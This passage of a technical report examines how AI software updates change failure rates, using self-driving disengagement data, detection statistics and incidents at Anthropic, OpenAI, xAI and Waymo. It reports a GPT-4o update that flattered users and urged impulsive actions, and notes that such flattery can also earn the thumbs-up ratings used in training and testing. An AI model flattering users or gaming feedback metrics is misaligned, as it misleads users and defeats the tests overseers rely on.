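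Neither result shows why a model got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answers for the same inputs change. Either could cause a model's errors on later headlines, but reweighting the old error rates corrects only for a changed mix of known topics. The framework also notes that the documents a language model retrieves can change as staff update them. A chatbot's answers could then get better or worse even if the model and the customers' questions stay the same.

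Most ageing experiments leave the model unchanged, whereas many operators retrain theirs regularly. Retraining on recent data limits the effects of age but risks new negative flips. If a model's error rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent in a year and the monitor still catches 90 per cent of the errors, system failures rise from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. In the monitor example above, an update that brought the component's error rate back to 4 per cent raised system failures to 1.45 per cent. Keeping the old model would then be safer until someone retuned the monitor.

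### Repairs in the laboratory

Faddi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience*, tested whether software reliability growth models can describe retraining. They attacked an image classifier with two kinds of images designed to fool it, retrained it repeatedly, and recorded the misclassifications. Growth models that included explanatory variables described these records better than models that used time alone. A separate regression model tracked the fall and recovery of the classifier's performance.

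The experiment shows that engineers can collect the kind of failure record that growth models need. But the researchers chose the attacks and when to retrain, so the measured failure rate partly reflects those choices. On a road, nobody controls how often a difficult image appears. A good fit to a laboratory record doesn't show that the curve will predict failures after the next retraining.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to do programming tasks) rewrites its own code after a failure. The system then tests the new version. If these edits worked like conventional repairs, they should fix the failure that prompted them more often than the agent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the new version solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3 per cent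 of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6 per cent of the time. A typical edit on one benchmark fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

The agents nevertheless improved. In the main run on that benchmark, the best score reached 0.50. In another run, each working version replaced its predecessor, and the score rose only from 0.20 to 0.233 in 80 rounds. Simulations by He show that selecting among edits that don't help on average could produce both results. For systems like this, reliability growth may depend mainly on the test that decides which versions to keep.

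Repairs can still target a particular failure. In He's controlled experiments, showing a small Qwen model the failure itself instead of a similar one raised the chance of a repair by 20 percentage points. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. Repairing the target failure often didn't improve performance on unseen questions. Those improvements came mostly when many failures shared one identifiable cause that an edit could remove.

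### From test scores to failure rates in use

All these experiments measure errors per test question, but a fault tree requires errors per demand in actual use. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, not reliability. To convert one error rate to the other, an analyst needs an operational profile, which the benchmarks do not provide. Benchmark designers often choose difficult questions because easy ones do not separate good models from better ones. A component in service may mostly receive inputs that every version handles correctly, in which case the flip rates above would be too high for it.

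Test sets are also too small to measure rare failures. Suppose an update makes a dangerous failure a hundred times more common, from one in a million requests to one in 10,000. A test of 3,000 typical requests would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The old version would almost certainly produce none, so about three times in four the test would show no difference.

The scores also don't measure how severe an error is. In one negative flip that Sheng and Lu use as an illustration, the old model answered a question about the loudest animal on Earth with "blue whale", which the test counts as correct, and the new model answered "howler monkey". An accuracy score would count that mistake as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

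## Failure records from deployed fleets and services

Cars tested on public roads meet difficult situations as often as they occur in real traffic, so their failure records reflect actual use without the conversion that benchmark results need. Most statistical work on such records uses reports from California. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars there to report their mileage and disengagements, which are switches from automated driving back to the human driver.

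### Growth models fitted to road tests

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of reports from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. Waymo recorded 528 disengagements in that time and kept updating its software. The researchers used eight models, following Littlewood and Strigini's advice not to rely on a single one. They predicted the median number of miles to the next disengagement with each model and checked the predictions against what happened.

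Goel-Okumoto predicted longer gaps than the other models, and Littlewood-Verrall predicted shorter ones. To check calibration, the researchers took each gap that occurred and found the model's predicted probability of a gap that long or shorter. If a model is well calibrated, a tenth of these probabilities fall below 0.1, half fall below 0.5, and so on. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

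Recalibration uses a model's past errors to correct its later predictions. If the next disengagement has come sooner than the predicted median 70 per cent of the time, instead of 50, the analyst treats the predicted distance as the 70th percentile and uses a shorter one as the median. In the Waymo data, this removed most of the bias and brought the models' predictions closer together, although Goel-Okumoto remained too optimistic. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the distances between disengagements are exponentially distributed, that is about 0.09 to 0.10 disengagements per 1,000 miles.

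Waymo's reports gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues placed the disengagements at random within each month, and repeated this to see whether the results changed. This method preserves the long-term trend, but it weakens the accuracy check because it removes any clusters within a month and because many of the gaps between disengagements that the models had to predict were simulated.

Companies began to report exact dates in December 2017. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used them to model individual cars from four developers over the next two years:

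| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 |

In their model, a car's expected disengagements on any day are its mileage times a rate shared by the whole fleet. They estimated this rate with growth models and with a spline, a flexible curve with no assumed shape. In the best-fitting growth models, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but the starting figure is uncertain because every disengagement in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

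Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet failed more often than others and found almost no sign of it. Cars that share software might well fail at similar rates, but the test could also have missed moderate differences, because Waymo had fewer than two disengagements per car and Cruise had about one for every two cars. The test also would not detect a bad release that affected every car in the same month, because it only compares cars with each other.

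### Overdispersion

In their 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements as monthly totals. Their model lets each company's rate change by a constant percentage every month:

expected disengagements in month t = miles × exp(α + βt)

The monthly change is exp(β) − 1. The 95 per cent intervals below follow from the paper's standard errors:

| Company | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval | Dispersion φ |
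|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | −20% to −6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% | 1.12 |

The last column measures overdispersion, which is variation beyond what a Poisson process produces. In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so chance alone would typically move the monthly count by about three in either direction. The statistic φ compares the actual scatter with this benchmark:

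φ = Σ ((observed − expected)² / expected) / degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of fitted constants. A Poisson process gives a φ of about 1, but Waymo's monthly counts had twice the variance expected from a Poisson process.

Extra scatter makes a trend harder to establish, so Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error by √φ, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. With the original error, the interval for Waymo's monthly change runs from −4.2 to +0.1 per cent and a decline looks likely, but the correction extends the upper end to +1.0 per cent. Over 24 months the best estimate compounds to a 40 per cent fall, and the corrected interval runs from a 72 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise. That range includes both the halving that Hong and colleagues estimated and no improvement. For Cruise and Pony AI the decline remains clear after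 the correction.

The correction increases the estimated error but doesn't explain the scatter in the monthly counts. Pan and colleagues suggest clustered months, a changing fleet or a different mix of routes as possible causes. Software updates could also produce it. If Waymo had driven the same mileage every month, using a release with an expected 6.2 disengagements a month for half the months and one with 12.4 for the other half, the average would be 9.3 a month and φ would be 2.03, as observed. Nobody can check this against the reports, because they give the car, date, place, cause and mileage but not the software release.

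### Newer fleets and software releases

The most recent of those disengagements is almost seven years old. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million miles of test driving between December 2024 and November 2025. The department says it did not design the disengagement reports for comparing companies, and that they exclude cars operating under deployment permits. We can therefore learn little about a company's commercial service from its disengagement record.

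Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculates from the DMV data that the developer Nuro's disengagement rate more than tripled, from one per 2,044 miles in 2024 to one per 646 miles in 2025. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 2024 and 244 in 2025, a difference too large for chance even if the variance were three times the Poisson value. The totals alone can't show whether the software, the routes or the drivers' instructions changed.

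California is now replacing the disengagement reports. The DMV finalized new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled among the new metrics. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV objects that companies overreported routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. Under the new rule, a test driver's takeover counts only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from driving reliably. The change should produce better data, but the new counts won't be comparable with the old ones, because a company could report far fewer events next year with the same cars.

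Some crash records do identify the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, collected 648 crashes of Waymo cars between June 2025 and April 2026 from reports to the US road safety regulator. After merging misspelt version names, it distinguishes three software versions. For exposure it relies on Waymo's published mileage, about 116 million miles in the period, which it divides between four cities:

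| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.2 |

The published mileage is not broken down by version, so calculating a failure rate for each version requires a further assumption about how far each one drove. Based on the city rates, a version that ran mainly in Phoenix would appear two or three times safer than one that ran mainly in San Francisco, even if the software made no difference. The city rates are rough because the paper splits the miles by each city's share of all Waymo's driving to the end of 2025. This probably gives Austin, the newest of the four services, too few recent miles and therefore too high a rate.

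Tesla owners voluntarily log, by software release, when they have to take over from Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software. Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled* (2025) covered the first weeks of version 13, for which Tesla had promised five to six times as many miles between necessary interventions as version 12.5. Version 12.5 had averaged 183 miles. On highways, version 13 averaged 723 miles in early data and 624 after the sample nearly doubled. Its overall average was 489 miles, 2.7 times that of version 12.5, based on roughly 33 disengagements. Allowing for chance, the improvement was probably between 1.9 and 3.9 times, less than Tesla had promised.

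Version 14 then brought a larger swing, according to Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog post analysing the volunteers' data up to June 2026. Version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure fell sharply as later builds came out. The peak came from a small group with early access. If those 9,300 miles had included only one disengagement, the 95 per cent interval for the true average would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles. That interval would include the later version 14 average of 1,950 miles over all roads.

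Roth finds that one build, version 14.3.2, was probably worse. More drives included a disengagement, though not a critical one, and the next build reversed the increase. Only 17 volunteers had usable data on critical disengagements for both versions 13 and 14. They chose their own roads and decided when to take over, so the data are better for detecting large changes than small ones.

### Why a falling trend is weak evidence of safety

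The disengagement rate depends both on how often a car gets into difficulty and on whether a system or person notices, so Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that it does not measure safety. Drivers take over when nothing is wrong, because they distrust the car in unfamiliar traffic or find the ride uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous moments that end well by luck. Their vigilance changes with the software too, since people tend to trust a better car more and watch it less.

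A car's published disengagement rate can fall while the car becomes more dangerous. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles and its driver catches nine. After an update it makes six over the same distance, but the driver has relaxed and catches only 70 per cent of them. Disengagements fall by about half, from 9 to 4.2, while uncaught errors rise from 1 to 1.8. A company judged on its disengagement rate would also have a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

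Even with a perfect measure of dangerous failures, a growth model can forecast well for years and still be wrong about the version just installed, because its data include no failures from that version. If the median distance between failures has been 7,500 miles and an update triples the failure rate, the new median is 2,500 miles, but the model's forecast stays as favorable as before until the first failure occurs. Zhao and colleagues could accept trend extrapolation for safety if someone showed that every update reduces dangerous failures, an argument they describe as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

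Extrapolation is nevertheless common. *How to Promote Autonomous Driving with Evolving Technology* (2025), a paper on pricing, bases its model of upgrades on the assumption that reliability improves steadily, citing a fall of about 29 per cent in California's disengagement rate between 2022 and 2023. Roth extends the Tesla data to the early 2030s, when he expects the cars to reach about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement, his estimate of Waymo's level when it removed its safety drivers. On the fitted line, miles per critical disengagement double every 0.97 years. By 2032, however, the top of the 90 per cent prediction interval is about 100 times the bottom, a difference equal to more than six years of growth on the line. The forecast date could easily be three years too early or too late, even without allowing for a bad release.

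Zhao and colleagues still see a use for the trends. A company that expects a disengagement every 10,000 miles can plan how many cars, drivers and months its next test needs, and an occasional bad forecast only wastes time. They also suggest using a growth model to provide the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference, which then assesses the current version from the miles that version has driven.

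That second use faces two practical obstacles. The analyst would first have to remove needless takeovers from the record and add the dangerous moments that nobody noticed. The model would also have to be well calibrated at high confidence, because the inference starts from strong beliefs about very low rates. Researchers have rarely checked such calibration, which takes a lot of data. Even with 528 disengagements, only about five should fall outside a well-calibrated model's 99 per cent predictions, too few to tell whether the true coverage is 99 or 98 per cent.

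*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to driving records. Its results apply only to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert used a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, and had not been changed. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that Covid-19 had altered the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising spurious alerts.

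In a 2021 research letter in *JAMA Network Open*, Wong and colleagues counted the same model's alerts at 24 US hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent after the first Covid-19 cases, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Reweighting the old error rates would not have corrected for this, because the pandemic had changed what a fever was likely to indicate.

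The alert count was available within days because nobody had to establish first which patients had sepsis. Without that information, the count could not be used as an error rate, since some of the additional alerts may have been correct. A fault tree for a missed case of sepsis would need the proportion of sepsis cases the model failed to flag, which can fall even when false alarms increase.

Monitoring over a longer period can still be inconclusive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) followed reported incidents with self-driving vehicles for 48 months, from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count rose very slightly, but when divided by the miles driven in California, it fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Since the average rate was 1.67, that slope would roughly halve the rate over the four years, but it was not statistically significant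 (p = 0.274). The paper suggests that growing use, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but neither trend is distinguishable from zero, and the incidents came from several jurisdictions while the miles came only from California.

### How long a change takes to show

The delay can be calculated in advance. Suppose a detector has a known probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p₀, and an update raises it to p₁. An analyst wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation for the number of demands is

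n = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 1,000 demands, n is about 8,000. Over that many demands, the expected number of failures is 8 for the old version and 16 for the new one, but actual counts vary by chance and their ranges overlap. An alarm set at 14 failures would go off 3.4 per cent of the time for the old version and 73 per cent of the time for the new one. Because failures come in whole numbers, detecting the rise 80 per cent of the time takes about 9,000 demands.

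The number of demands needed to detect a rise in the failure rate depends mostly on the size of the rise. From a rate of 1 failure per 1,000 demands, detecting a tenfold increase takes about 300 demands, but detecting an increase of a fifth, to 1.2 per 1,000, takes about 165,000. Rarer failures also require proportionally more demands, so detecting a rise from one to two per million takes about 8 million.

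These figures are optimistic because they treat the old pfd as known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, each version needs about 18,500 demands to reveal a doubling. If failures cluster as Waymo's monthly counts did, with a φ of 2, that number doubles. All these figures assume that someone recognizes and records every failure.

An analyst who runs a separate 5 per cent test on each week's data, and stops at the first significant result, has a 93 per cent chance of a false alarm within a year if nothing has changed. Sequential monitoring accounts for repeated looks at the data. For the detector, the analyst keeps a running score, adding ln(p₁/p₀), here 0.693, after each failure and subtracting about 0.001 after each success. The score falls by an average of about 0.31 per 1,000 demands at the old pfd and rises by about 0.39 at the doubled pfd. The analyst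 raises an alarm if the score reaches an upper limit and accepts the old rate if it reaches a lower one. With the same error probabilities as before, the limits are about 2.77 and −1.56, and the test detects a doubling after around 5,000 demands on average instead of 8,000.

The date of an update is known, so the score can start at zero when the new version is installed. Drift can begin at any time, and months of good performance beforehand would push the score so low that a later rise in failures would take far too long to detect. The usual remedy, a cumulative sum chart, resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative and has only an upper limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but later detection. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing the method according to how serious false alarms and late detection would be. They also suggest monitoring inputs, human overrides and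 tool errors alongside failures, and warn that dependence between successive observations can invalidate a simple test.

The fleet of 1,000 cars described earlier meets 1,000 obstacles a week, so it takes five weeks to reach 5,000 demands. If the developer releases a new version every fortnight, each version meets only 2,000 obstacles before it is replaced. With a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent, a version would have to miss about four times as many obstacles as before for there to be an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change in that fortnight.

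## Incidents traced to a change in the model or its software

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain about poor answers. The complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the poor answers to three faults in the company's infrastructure, the software that passes requests to the model and turns its output into text. The model's weights presumably did not change.

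### Three faults under one model name

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts, of up to a million tokens. The fault affected about 0.8 per cent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour of 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.

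A misrouted request can still get a correct answer. The overall error rate is the average of the rates on the right and wrong servers, weighted by their shares of requests, and the postmortem gives neither rate. If, for illustration, the rates were 5 per cent on the right servers and 10 per cent on the wrong ones, the overall error rate would have been 5.04 per cent at first and 5.8 per cent in the worst hour. The twentyfold rise in misrouting would then have raised the error rate by only about 15 per cent.

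The same invented rates show why tests could easily miss the problem. By the earlier formula for detecting a rise above a known rate, an analyst would need about 1.8 million graded answers to detect the first increase, from 5 to 5.04 per cent, and about 4,800 to detect the increase to 5.8 per cent. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so some of the damage did not show up in its benchmarks. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where faulty routing can affect the tests.

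The bad answers were also unevenly spread. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so the requests within one conversation were not independent tests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The risk also depended on where the customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, Anthropic's direct customers were at least 2,000 times as likely to have a request misrouted as Vertex AI customers. Failure data from one platform would have been a poor predictor of failure rates on the others.

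The second fault came from a configuration error made on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so an English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault came from a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected what they believed to be the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and the same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. The Jelinski-Moranda model does not allow for a repair that removes one fault and activates another.

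Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on that model on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after complaints consistent with the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but the company reversed the change there too as a precaution.

Throughout these changes, customers saw the same model names. Anthropic's direct customers who used Sonnet 4 were in effect using at least six versions:

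| Period in 2025 | Known problems with Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| Before 5 August | None of the three |
| 5 to 24 August | About 0.8% of requests misrouted |
| 25 to 28 August | Misrouting and stray characters, possibly the token-selection bug |
| 29 August to 2 September | The same, with misrouting up to 16% in one hour |
| 3 and 4 September | Misrouting, possibly the token-selection bug |
| 5 to 16 September | Possibly misrouting, until the fix had reached every server |

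Some of these start and end dates are uncertain. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the start of the third fault. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the routing bug had lasted until 4 September. But according to the postmortem, Anthropic began to deploy the fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September. A customer who got a bad answer on 10 September can't tell from these dates whether the fixed routing software handled the request.

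### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal, a score used in training to make some responses more likely than others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

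The new version had done well in most of the tests before its release. OpenAI reports that:

- Its offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

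The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favorable numbers and released the update.

The A/B test was probably a weak check for flattery, because its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to earn. Flattery could therefore improve both the training score and the test result. If a flattering version passes a test as often as a good one, a pass gives the assessor no evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

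By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the model's prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April.

Within a week, the name GPT-4o covered at least three configurations: the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with an edited prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people could be using different versions at the same time. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

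OpenAI published no failure rate for either version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users, but that figure measures use rather than failures. Counting failures would require a rule for deciding when agreement becomes flattery. For example, praise for a business plan might be correct if the plan is sound but a failure if it is reckless.

### An unauthorized prompt

The shortest of these incidents involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The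 Decoder reports that xAI restored the previous prompt.

The evidence that the prompt caused the failures is strong, because they were so specific and ended when xAI restored the old text. The exact time of the prompt change is slightly ambiguous. xAI's statement gives it in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May. If xAI meant standard time literally, clocks in California showed 4:15. The one-hour difference matters to an analyst dividing a log of replies between the two prompts, because the whole incident lasted only a few hours.

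Grok's earlier error rate would not have helped predict this incident. A fault tree would need a separate basic event for it, "someone changes the prompt without review", joined to ordinary model errors by an OR gate. The rate of that event depends on the company's controls. IT-Online reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its existing review process. According to The Decoder, xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, so there were at least two such incidents in about three months. Neither xAI nor the press reported how many prompt changes were made in that time or how many replies were affected.

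xAI promised stricter checks, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and public copies of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The public copies can give customers a dated history of one part of the version, provided that they match the prompt in use. They do not reveal changes to the weights or the serving software.

### A Waymo release and stopped school buses

Waymo's school bus recall is better documented because the company had to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo submitted in December 2025, covers 3,067 vehicles and dates the fault to the software release of 20 August 2025 and the remedy to the release of 5 November. Between those releases, some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its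 stop arm was still out.

Before the August release, Waymo had already designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way. The existing feature failed because its input from another part of the software had changed. A monitor tuned to one version's errors can fail in a similar way when a new version makes different errors.

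Waymo's filing with NHTSA gives these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Affected release, broadly deployed in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case, found through Waymo's field monitoring |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers identify the fault and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release the fix outside its normal schedule |
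| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches the cars in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

No collisions occurred. Before the recall, NHTSA suspected that the problem might be older. It opened an investigation in October after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered earlier similar incidents likely because the cars had driven more than 100 million miles. Such incidents would be compatible with Waymo's account, because a car can pass a stopped bus for more than one reason.

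### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo on 20 November that the fix was not working. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place.

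However, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the recordings of the 19 violations from 19 August to 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so all five cars could still have been running the old software. Knowing whether any of them had the fix would require each car's installation date.

This doesn't explain the later violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* quotes a district official who reported a 20th citation as of 1 December. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations between the update and late January 2026.

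The violation rate still appears to have fallen. The first 19 violations occurred over about 12 school weeks. If holidays took up three weeks between 17 November and late January, four violations in the remaining six and a half weeks amount to about 0.6 a week, 60 per cent fewer than before. If the rate had not changed, a split at least this favorable would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. However, the count of four is a minimum, and the comparison assumes that Waymo's cars met school buses equally often in both periods.

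One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether its signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as the National Transportation Safety Board describes in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simple fault tree for such violations would need both routes:

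```
Car passes a stopped school bus
└─ OR
   ├─ Software wrongly drives on by itself
   └─ Remote help fails
      └─ AND
         ├─ Software asks a remote worker
         └─ Worker gives the wrong answer
```

A software fix can make the first route less likely and the second more likely. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses, the old software wrongly drives on five times and asks for help ten times, and that remote workers are wrong 2 per cent of the time. The expected number of violations is 5 + 10 × 0.02 = 5.2. If the new software wrongly drives on an average of 0.5 times but asks for help 100 times, the expected number is 0.5 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.5. The software's own error rate falls by 90 per cent, but violations fall by only about half. It is unclear from the January case alone whether the fix made Waymo's cars ask for help more often.

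In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after November 2025 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

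The failure rate may have fallen even if most incidents occurred after the fix, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. About 36 weeks, excluding school holidays, then passed before the query opened. If the rate had not changed, and all the earlier incidents came from those nine weeks, about 80 per cent of incidents would have occurred after the fix. A bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen by about three quarters, and a share above 80 per cent would mean that it had risen.

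Waymo's statement about citations might suggest that all the later incidents occurred by the end of March, which would place them within only about 15 school weeks. If they were a bare majority of all incidents, the incident rate would have fallen by about 40 per cent in that period. The split is not public, and according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. The absence of citations since March is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the period includes the summer holidays, when school buses make far fewer stops.

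Calculating a probability of failure on demand (pfd) would require the number of stopped school buses that the cars met. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States, but the 1.5 violations a week were in Austin alone. With 3,000 encounters a week nationally, dividing Austin's violations by the total would give a pfd of 0.0005. If a tenth of those encounters were in Austin, the pfd there would be 0.005. NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week also covers all the cities, and it includes miles driven at night and in August, when the cars meet hardly any school buses.

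### Rollbacks, new releases and recall dates

The incidents differ in how the developers ended them and what they measured:

| Product | What changed | Remedy | Published measure | Unchanged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Serving software | New routing rules and rollbacks | Share of requests misrouted | Sonnet 4 |
| GPT-4o | Weights | Prompt edit, then rollback | None | GPT-4o |
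| Grok | Prompt | Rollback | None | Grok |
| Waymo cars | Driving software | New release | Violations and citations | 5th Generation ADS |

A rollback makes the cause easier to establish. If failures begin with a change and stop when the developer reverses it, few other explanations fit both dates. The rollback also returns users to a version with its own failure record, which applies again as long as the rest of the configuration and the pattern of use are the same.

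Waymo released a new version in November rather than rolling back to an earlier one. The release contained the fix and other improvements to its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses, so a fall in violations can't be credited to the fix alone. The new version also had no record on public roads when it was released.

The date of a recall is not a reliable boundary between versions either. Waymo filed the school bus recall more than three weeks after the last car had received the fix. The delay was longer in an earlier recall over collisions with gates and chains. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the improved software had reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, but Waymo did not decide on the recall until 1 May 2025. Dividing the failures at the recall date would assign four months of driving with the new software to the old version.

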